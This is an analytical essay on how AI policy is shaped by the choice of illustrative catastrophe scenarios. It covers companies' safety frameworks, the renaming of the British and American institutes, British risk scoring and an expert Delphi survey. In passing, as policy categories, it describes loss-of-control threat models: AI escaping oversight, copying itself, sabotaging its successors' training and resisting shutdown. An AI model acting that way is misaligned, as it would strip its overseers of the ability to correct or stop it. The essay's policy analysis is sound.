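# How choosing illustrative catastrophe scenarios shapes AI policy agendas

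## What a catastrophe scenario is and how it enters policy

A catastrophe scenario is an account of how a disaster might unfold, written so that people can prepare for it, argue about it or try to prevent it. Emergency planners have long used such scenarios for floods, epidemics and war. Governments and AI companies now use them to explain the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their usual examples are an engineered pandemic, a large cyberattack and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. An institution's headline scenario is the example it puts first when it explains why it is acting on AI.

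The choice of scenario may matter a good deal to policy. An agency that leads with a pandemic will probably hire biologists, which it probably wouldn't do if it led with a cyberattack. But the agency may instead have decided whom to hire first and chosen the scenario afterwards, and it is hard to tell these two cases apart.

### Hazards, scenarios and threat models

A hazard is a source of possible harm. The United Nations disaster-risk office (UNDRR) gives its standard wording in *Definition*, which covers any "process, phenomenon or human activity" that may kill or injure people, damage property, disrupt society or degrade the environment. For AI, the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI hazards" for potential dangers and "AI incidents" for harms that have already happened.

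A scenario describes a course of events. *Workshop on the Use of Scenarios in the Sixth Assessment Report* (2023), from the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, calls scenarios plausible descriptions of the future that rest on a consistent set of assumptions and are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A threat model is a narrower, step-by-step account of who or what causes a harm, by what means and against whom.

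An AI model's ability to find flaws in software is a hazard. A scenario describes harm that could result, such as ransomware closing a region's hospitals for a week. The threat model specifies the criminal group, the AI model it rents, the flaw in the hospitals' booking system and the reason the backups fail. A minister can give a speech using only the scenario, but designing a test also requires knowing which step the AI is supposed to make easier.

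### Exploring, planning and persuading

Climate scientists mostly use scenarios to explore. They work through several futures with different assumptions about, say, technology and prices, and compare the results.

Emergency planners need a single version of each risk to work out how many beds and generators to have ready. They use the reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the most severe version they still judge plausible enough to prepare for. Britain's planners write one for every entry in the country's risk register. A risk register is a government's ranked list of the emergencies it plans for, usually scored by likelihood and impact. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the current edition, published in July 2026, assumes that half the population falls ill in a "disease X" pandemic, one caused by a pathogen nobody has yet identified. The UK government's *A Guide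 to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) adds that the true share could be higher or lower.

Campaigners choose scenarios to persuade. In *Catastrophic AI Scenarios*, a page from the campaigning Future of Life Institute, Eisenpress (2024) describes bioweapons, cyberattacks and rogue AI, but says these are not "even the most likely risks". He chose cases where the danger is already visible. This is a reasonable way to make a danger believable, but scenarios chosen this way are a poor basis for dividing a budget.

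A scenario written for one of these purposes can mislead people who want it for another. On 16 July 2009, early in the swine flu pandemic, Britain's Chief Medical Officer held a briefing, and newspapers reported that 65,000 people could die in a "worst-case scenario". About 30 had died by then. The final count was 460, according to PharmaTimes' *Swine flu* (2011). The planning figure had helped the health service decide how to staff for a bad winter, but readers took it as a forecast. Andrew Miller, who chaired the parliamentary inquiry, complained that people think such scenarios "describe something that is likely to happen", according to UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011). His committee wanted ministers to publish a "most probable" scenario as well. The UK Health Security Agency now states that its worst cases are "not a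 prediction of what is most likely to happen". A label may not be enough, since the 2009 reports also used the words "worst-case".

An example from AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research, and then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises to prepare it. Its stated goal was "predictive accuracy", and it called the work "not a recommendation or exhortation". A critic wrote in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* that people broadly received it as a recommendation anyway, and as a cautionary tale about competition with China. The forecast itself was also easy to misread, and the group later added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI and that its median estimates were somewhat later. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. Axios'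 *First look* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the group was itself campaigning, with a new essay that proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. This doesn't make the original forecast insincere, but people now read it as part of a campaign.

### The main AI scenarios

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) is the closest thing to an official survey of AI dangers, based on evidence published before December 2025.

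In the engineered pandemic scenario, someone uses AI to help design or produce a pathogen. Policy documents usually group this scenario with other chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. It is unclear how much the need to obtain materials still limits novices. In the cyberattack scenario, AI finds weaknesses in software and writes code to exploit them. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups already use such tools.

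Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They judged that 2025 models lacked the abilities this would require but were gaining relevant ones. Mass manipulation is the use of AI-written content to shift the beliefs of large numbers of people. In experiments, such content can be as persuasive as human writing, but documented real-world cases were not yet widespread.

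The remaining two scenarios get less attention. In concentration of power, a company, a government or a faction uses AI to gain a position that nobody else can check. India's technology minister mentions this scenario in his foreword to the Bengio report, but the executive summary has no heading for it. Accumulating harm happens through many small events rather than in a single disaster. The closest category in the British register is "chronic" risks, which gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The government counts the evolving impact of AI among these risks and assesses them by a separate method.

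### One invented agency, from scenario to budget

Suppose a country sets up an AI Risk Office. The office and all its numbers are imaginary.

The Office picks the engineered pandemic. Its analysts write a threat model in which a lone attacker, with a biology degree but no laboratory training, asks a chatbot for help with the practical work of producing a known virus. Perhaps without noticing, they have made two large decisions, to leave out states and trained scientists as attackers and to leave out AI that designs new pathogens.

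Next they need a capability threshold, a level of model ability that is meant to trigger stated safeguards. They guess that 5 in 100 such people would succeed with a search engine and decide that a doubling is intolerable, so they set the threshold at 10 in 100. They are trying to limit uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had.

A contractor then recruits 200 novices, gives half of them the model and the other half a search engine, and asks them all to carry out a harmless stand-in procedure. If five people succeed with the search engine and ten succeed with the model, the difference could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of that size, the contractor would need roughly 430 people in each group. The Office can't afford that, so it accepts the smaller trial.

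Its lawyers write the trial into a bill. Developers must run the trial before releasing a frontier model, and if the model crosses the threshold, they must filter biology questions and notify the Office. The finance ministry grants 20 million a year, of which 12 million goes to trials and a secure laboratory, 5 million to biologists and 3 million to everything else. The following year's negotiation starts from those shares. If the cyber team can't hire because of this split, that is crowding out, which means that one risk loses attention or money to another.

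If the Office had led with a cyberattack scenario, the threshold might have been an unaided break-in to a simulated company network, and the money would have gone to security engineers. A scenario of accumulating harm would have given it no obvious place to set a threshold. But none of these steps was automatic. Another office could start from the same pandemic scenario and spend its 20 million on vaccines and on monitoring sewage for new viruses.

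### How a scenario gets onto the agenda

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon proposed that three streams run through government more or less separately: problems that people want solved, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the idea to an older "garbage can" theory of organisations, in which problems and solutions exist independently and combine unpredictably. A proposal has a chance of being adopted when the streams meet, during a policy window that DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often fleeting.

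One example comes from Washington in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had just left the AI company Anthropic, posted that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress called for action. Congress had a problem to address and policies to consider. Representative Ted Lieu was pushing a bill to require a human-activated "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI. But the politics were unfavorable, as the House had four working days left before the election and its leaders gave no sign of planning a broad push to regulate AI.

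Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that a legislature can deal seriously with only a few issues at once, so most policies stay the same for years and then change abruptly. A new policy image, the mixture of fact and feeling through which people understand an issue, often sets off the change. At a June 2025 congressional hearing (U.S. Congress, 2025), Representative Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix*, told colleagues that the film's rogue army was a form of artificial general intelligence, and went straight on to China's drive to dominate that technology. He used an image of machines escaping human control in an argument about a rival state. Images also affect who takes up an issue, since a rogue army sounds like a matter for a defence committee in a way that a biased hiring program does not.

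Deborah Stone examined blame in an article on causal stories in Political Science Quarterly (1989). The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* lists her four kinds: accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. Each points to a different culprit and so to a different remedy. For example, the same deadly outbreak, begun with a chatbot's advice, could be described in all four ways. As an intentional act, it is a terrorist's crime and calls for policing. As an inadvertent one, it is the result of a company releasing a model without foreseeing the use, which calls for testing and liability. As an accident that nobody could have prevented, it calls for the state to stock vaccines. In the mechanical version, someone's purpose works through a device that merely carries it out, and attention turns to the design of the device.

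Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and society, offers a broader idea, "sociotechnical imaginaries", which she defines as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, apply the term to AI risk, a slight stretch since nobody desires a catastrophe. They compared three texts: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments stop it; the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technology; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which puts the needs of marginalised communities first. They found that all three present a future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. They then point to laws and institutions that reflect a similar outlook, such as the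 2023 US executive order that set a regulatory trigger at 10²⁶ computing operations.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare the texts carefully, though they use only one document per camp. Their case for a link between these texts and policy is much weaker. People worried about pandemics, cyberattacks or loss of control could all support a limit on computing power, so we can't infer from such a limit which scenario, if any, led to it. Oldenburg and Papyshev concede that they do not know how these ideas reach policymakers and leave that question to interviews. The process may also differ between countries. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read Swedish newspaper opinion pieces going back to the early 2010s and provisionally found that academics were steering the debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet.

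### Did the scenario cause the policy?

A claim that a scenario caused a policy should pass four checks:

1. The scenario came before the policy.
2. Its wording, or some equally specific detail, can be followed from one document to the next until it reaches the policy.
3. Places that chose a different scenario, or none, ended up with a different policy.
4. Rival explanations, such as lobbying, an election, a real incident or competition with another country, account for the result less well.

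Many published claims go no further than the second check. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that in 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, issued a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated its words to the European Parliament that September. The statement came first and the wording matches, so it can explain the speech, but it can't explain the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which came two years earlier.

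Their Californian example has a different weakness. The same Center co-drafted SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harms from AI, so shared language is to be expected. It shows that one group worked on both texts, but not whether the scenario influenced any legislators. The governor rejected the bill. Bareis and colleagues also suggest that Andreessen's closeness to Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of US policy. This is an odd claim, because Oldenburg and Papyshev chose Andreessen's manifesto as their example of hostility to AI regulation. Even if the claim were right, his closeness to Vance would not pass any of the four checks.

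The third check can overturn a conclusion that the documents seem to support. In the 2026 edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues justify their focus on "emerging risks" by citing the language about dangers at the "frontier" in the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. But the 2025 edition came out of the same summit and also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, so the declaration alone can't explain why the 2026 edition dropped them. Comparisons between countries are harder to find because governments attend the same summits and read the same reports, so they seldom choose their scenarios independently.

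A scenario may also influence what a bill proposes or whether Congress votes on it. Solender does not give the date of Lieu's bill. If Lieu wrote it before Coxon's post, the warning in that post cannot be why he proposed a kill switch, though it could still be why Congress votes on one.

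## Who has chosen the AI scenarios, and on what grounds

AI companies have chosen many of the scenarios. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, a document listing the dangers a company watches for and the safeguards it plans if a model becomes capable of causing them. Eleven other companies followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later built on these frameworks. This influence was intended. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the thinking behind Anthropic's policy, describes a hope that governments with the will to act would treat voluntary policies as a "floor" for regulation.

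Few people decide what goes on these lists. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and recommends safeguards, which company leaders can accept or reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. It is unclear how OpenAI now staffs this work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

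### What the companies track

The table below draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. OpenAI has two rows because in May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under EU and Californian rules. The last two rows come from frameworks that Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025.

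| Company and version | Weapons | Cyberattack | AI acting or advancing beyond control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical, biological | No threshold | Sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | No |
| OpenAI, own framework, April 2025 | Chemical, biological | Yes | AI self-improvement | No |
| OpenAI, legal framework, May 2026 | CBRN | Yes | Loss of control | Exploratory |
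| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN | Yes | Automated AI research; misalignment | Exploratory |
| Meta, version 2 | Chemical, biological | Yes | Loss of control | No |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Advanced autonomy | No |
| Amazon, February 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Automated AI research | No |

All six companies list biological weapons, and all but Anthropic list cyberattacks. The omission is odd, because in the rules it has proposed for governments, Anthropic prioritizes offensive cyber operations alongside biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. None of the companies has a category for accumulating harm. Concentration of power comes up only indirectly, in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which covers progress fast enough to upset the global balance of power.

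The companies have also changed what they mean by loss of control. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself and gathers the resources to keep running. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing, explaining that it had originally wanted to "establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". Six months later, OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics because the threat models were not mature enough.

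Both companies gave more weight to AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI reasons that progress could become too fast for people to oversee. The companies' firmest thresholds for "loss of control" now concern whether AI can do their own researchers' jobs, though a minister who hears the term may picture an escaped program.

### What they added and dropped

OpenAI's April 2025 revision is the best documented of these decisions, because the company published its criteria. It tracks a capability only if the risk is:

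1. plausible, with an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm;
2. measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm;
3. severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
4. "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021;
5. "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that the harm is immediate or that no feasible remedy could prevent it.

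OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories, arguing that many of the problems need society-level solutions and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It didn't say which criterion persuasion failed. The fifth seems most likely, since public opinion usually shifts gradually and other people can respond. But that criterion also excludes most accumulating harm, however large the total.

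The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem of AI persuasion but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed to the old framework's highest threshold, a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. The objection is fair, because such a model would pose a different kind of danger from large amounts of mediocre propaganda, and OpenAI's stated reasons mostly concern the latter.

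Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, adding a threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, said the change built on the company's own research into how AI manipulates people. Google agrees with OpenAI about some of the facts. It describes the harm as slower than in other categories and thinks society can defend itself. It treats these as reasons to avoid very costly security, but still keeps the category.

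OpenAI then listed manipulation as a risk again, in the document it wrote for regulators. The EU's code of practice names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess, and OpenAI says it wrote the document to meet such rules, so the reason for this listing is unusually clear. However, OpenAI sets no levels of manipulative ability and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Its own framework still leaves persuasion out.

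The same code may have influenced Google, which signed it shortly before adding a manipulation category. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 and has no such category. This pattern is consistent with the code having an influence, but three companies are a small sample, and Google was already studying manipulation.

Anthropic gave less explanation for its choices. Version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, added sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, such as the training of their successors. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had never made a formal category. Williams and Freund found no stated reason for the removals and suggested that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The company did explain the rewrite as a whole, saying it no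 longer thought it could keep some demanding commitments unless its competitors made them too. That explains why it would promise less, but not why it removed nuclear weapons and kept biological ones.

Anthropic redefined the remaining categories in later versions. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now describes a model that could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In July it revised the automated research threshold, which it admitted had "proven difficult to operationalize".

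Meta has added loss of control to its framework and presented the addition as part of evaluating a broader range of risks as models advance. OpenAI's list may change again, because the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) to revise its framework to reflect what future models can do and where they operate.

### From safety to security

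Governments chose their own scenarios. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it planned to study AI abilities useful to attackers, effects on society, the security of AI systems and loss of control. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He added a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, to work on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. His department said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

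Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and for much of its research this was true. Its staff kept studying loss of control and persuasion, although the new name did not suggest this. In December 2025 they and their colleagues published an experiment in *Science* on AI and political opinion, with nearly 77,000 participants.

The American change went further. The US AI Safety Institute had described its remit as risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. He also told it to compare American AI with that of adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems and guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The new remit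 left out individual rights, and Lutnick did not mention loss of control.

Neither government presented new evidence that bias had become less harmful or that weapons had become more harmful. Politics explains the timing better. The American change came after a new president took office. The British one came three days after Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, though Kyle did not give that as his reason. In both countries the weapons and cyber scenarios were already on the list, so they can't by themselves explain why other subjects were removed.

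### The grounds for choosing

Severity is the most obvious ground for choosing a scenario. An institution with a few dozen testers can't test for everything, and a high threshold keeps them focused on the harms that would be hardest to recover from. Where to set that threshold is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's own framework sets it at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework it wrote for regulators sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so a thousand separate deaths would not count.

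A severe scenario can also be given lower priority for other reasons. OpenAI accepts that nuclear and radiological capabilities could pose risks of severe harm, yet it moved them from its tracked list to its research list. It argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that fissile material is hard to get. The first reason concerns whether the company can run the test, and the second concerns how likely the harm is.

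A good reason to choose risks that can be tested is that a threshold nobody can measure will never trigger a safeguard. Anthropic says it worries about automated research in several fields, including energy and weapons, but for now it tests only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. The danger is that institutions will list only the risks they already know how to test.

Whether a scenario counts as testable also depends on whether someone has funded a test for it. Google told Axios that it had developed new evaluations for manipulation, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In research described in March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) recorded people's attitudes and then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group interacted with an AI explicitly told to steer them, another with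 an AI that had no such explicit instruction, and a third with no AI. The researchers then measured attitudes again and looked for changes in behaviour. Such experiments can't show how a manipulation campaign would affect a whole country, but biological tests also rely on stand-ins.

Companies also ask whether a harm depends on frontier AI. If someone could cause it with just a search engine, restricting the newest models will achieve little. Applied strictly, this test could exclude fraud and propaganda, which are old but may become far more common when AI makes them cheap. OpenAI's wording avoids that mistake by counting an outcome as new if its scale or cost is new, so cheap mass persuasion might qualify. Another difficulty is that abilities spread beyond frontier models. Other people can adapt openly released models in private, where the original developer's safeguards no longer help.

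Choosing scenarios that fit existing security agencies has practical advantages. Weapons specialists in government have classified knowledge that companies lack, and police and intelligence services can act on a warning. The British institute can pass its findings on criminal misuse to the Home Office through its link with the department. But an institution that chooses this way will favour harms with an identifiable attacker, preferably a foreign one. Biased hiring software has no attacker, so it may fall to an equality regulator with few technical staff. Secrecy is another drawback, because outsiders can't check a classified threat model.

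Expert agreement depends on the question asked and on who counts as an expert, though it seems a more neutral ground for choosing a scenario. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in 2026 that almost every AI leader it asked in private named a "killer pathogen" as the greatest worry. In support, it cited a survey of 24 risks in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 12%, even with efforts to reduce the risk. Those capabilities include much more than making pathogens. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The article's other evidence was an open letter on bioweapons from the heads of the AI businesses at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. These executives know the technology well but have a stake in what governments do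 about it.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West object to letting such people decide at all. The paper is mainly about military AI, but its argument applies more widely. It draws on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate a risk and leave society to decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, a figure the public could compare with everyday dangers. AI companies, by contrast, both measure the risk and decide what is acceptable.

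That criticism was more accurate in 2023 than it is in 2026. Legislators have since set some limits themselves, and the 50-death figure in OpenAI's second framework matches the one in California law. But the legislators started from categories that the companies had largely written.

### Do the scenarios serve the companies?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Critics have since treated the statement as the clearest case of an industry choosing the danger it wants governments to concentrate on.

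Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, compares AI executives to the cigarette executives who responded to evidence of harm in 1953 by calling for more research. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives have found a better strategy, which is to talk about future harms so large that present ones look minor. He notes that American policy documents from 2016 and European ones from 2021 did not include societal collapse among the risks of AI. Politicians in early 2023 were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. Von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement that September and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

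The statement's wording supports Kayser-Bril's case. It contains no call for a law and no deadline, so a company could sign it without changing anything it did. Six days before it was published, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, the EU law then under negotiation. He took this back within days, but he had still resisted a law and warned of the end of humanity within the same week. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked than that they conspired.

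But his account has weaknesses. He attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it but did not publish it. The first two names on it were Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about AI's dangers, and Yoshua Bengio, a university professor. The idea also didn't begin with the industry. Alan Turing said in 1951, decades before anyone sold chatbots, that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. The companies may still have been insincere, but they can at most have amplified a scenario that already existed without them.

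The AI Act is also a poor example of catastrophe scenarios distracting lawmakers from present harms. The version negotiators agreed on in December 2023 kept the rules on AI in hiring and lending, and added duties for makers of general-purpose models that the Commission had not proposed in 2021. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of the older rules, but it was responding to a broad campaign to make European business more competitive.

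Defenders of the companies also point to the companies' behavior when legislatures take the scenarios seriously. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harms that was later vetoed, while Hinton and Bengio supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In November 2025, a political fund backed by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores sponsored a New York bill that would require large developers to plan for catastrophic harms.

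The companies' opposition to SB 1047 is strong evidence against some critics' claim that the companies want strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford. But it is what we would expect if Kayser-Bril is right that they want talk of catastrophe without the rules.

He has a harder time explaining actions that cost a company money. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It took these steps after a security incident involving another AI company, Hugging Face, and early signs that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the highest cyber threshold. By September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra had reached that threshold. An announcement like this also advertises a powerful product, but delaying the product costs the company money.

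The critics have better evidence in the companies' own lists of risks. A government that copied its priorities from those lists would have no category for discrimination or ordinary fraud, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its list, although persuasion is closer to its everyday business than pathogens are. The companies have usage policies and research teams for such harms, but they make their commitments to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready in the frameworks. An ordinary usage policy has no capability threshold that could delay a release.

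## Ranking candidate scenarios by likelihood and harm

AI companies list the dangers they watch for but don't rank them. The British government ranks the emergencies it plans for, based on estimates of each scenario's likelihood and harm. It publishes much of its method, so we can work out how the AI scenarios would rank under it.

### How Britain scores a scenario

The 2026 register covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. For each risk, officials in the responsible government department or agency write the reasonable worst-case scenario, estimate its likelihood and impact, and answer challenges from experts in industry, charities, universities and government.

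The likelihood score applies only to the worst case as written, not to any cyberattack, for example. UK officials estimate the chance that this version will happen at least once within five years, or within two years for malicious attacks, because those threats can change quickly. For impact, they score seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, damage to the economy and disruption to essential services. The table gives the likelihood bands, which did not change between 2025 and 2026, and two of the impact scales from the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025).

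| Score | Chance within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The disease X pandemic has a 5 for impact and a 4 for likelihood. In the 2025 edition, cyberattacks on infrastructure had the same likelihood score but a 3 for impact, though that was an average over several scenarios that the government grouped to protect sensitive details.

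The top band for deaths has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills 1,001 people gets the same score as one that kills ten million. This may not matter much for ordinary emergencies, but it makes the scale nearly useless for comparing an engineered pandemic with human extinction. Likelihood scores are also hard to compare, because they cover two years for attacks and five for accidents. A 4% chance gets a 3 in both cases, but that works out at about 2% a year for an attack and about 0.8% for an accident.

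A scenario also has to be likely enough to make the list. An official note published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes an older version of the method, in which the general minimum is a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event happening in the next year. The note also gives this minimum as 0.00001%, which must be a mistake, because 1 in 100,000 is 0.001%. An attack can qualify instead if there is credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable. In its 2026 guide, the government says only that planners exclude "highly unlikely extremes", so the minimum may have changed.

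A loss-of-control scenario would be hard to include in the ranking under these rules. If no person intends the harm, officials have no attacker to assess, so the scenario would have to meet the minimum probability. Nobody can reliably estimate such a small probability for something that has never happened. Officials can also leave a risk out of the ranking, while keeping it under review, because there is too little evidence to assess it.

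The impact of AI is one of the 26 chronic risks in the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Officials study these risks by considering possible futures and the links between systems, because they find the usual scoring less effective for problems that last for years. When they update the main register, they must show how chronic risks affect sudden ones. So if AI makes cyberattacks easier, the officials responsible for the cyberattack entry should account for that. They could do the same for biological attacks, but not for loss of control over AI unless the register has an entry for it. The 2025 edition had no such entry among its 89 risks, and the technology entries that the government added in 2026 concern data infrastructure and digital failures.

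In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee criticised an earlier version of the method for its secrecy and its two-year horizon, which then applied to accidents as well as attacks. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the method for the Cabinet Office, said in *Building resilience* (2023) that planners should consider several scenarios for each risk and pay more attention to how one failure sets off another. The government has since extended the horizon to five years for non-malicious risks, started to use more varied scenarios and published its previously classified analysis of chronic risks.

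It is hard to say how much of this the reviewers achieved, because similar lessons emerged from Covid-19 at about the same time. Before 2023, the pandemic entry assumed a disease like influenza. The government itself cites Covid-19 as its reason for using more varied scenarios.

### What 272 experts ranked highest

The survey that Axios cited for its 12% figure, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), compares AI risks directly. In it, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

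For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once on the assumption that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and once on the assumption that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Besides a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, the researchers counted comparable harm in other areas as a catastrophe, such as the global collapse of democracy. These are the average chances of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

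| Risk | No new safeguards | 95% interval | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With safeguards, every risk still had at least a 5% chance, and environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and three other risks were above 10%.

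These results help less than they seem to in choosing a headline scenario. The five average severities are practically tied, at between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. Weapons and cyberattacks form a single category, so we can't tell whether the experts feared a pathogen more than an attack on computer networks. The "dangerous capabilities" category also includes both, along with deception and AI systems that copy themselves. The category closest to loss of control is AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, at about 17% without new safeguards and 9% with them. Someone who already favored any of the three headline scenarios could cite these results as support.

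The experts didn't agree on priorities either. When the researchers asked them to name up to three top concerns from the full list, only 27% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralization came second with 24%.

The definition of catastrophe also affects the ranking. A definition that treats a million deaths as equivalent to a $100 billion loss in effect values each death at $100,000. The top bands in the British register start at about 1,000 deaths and £10 billion, or £10 million per death, more than a hundred times as much. At that rate, a $100 billion loss would be equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths.

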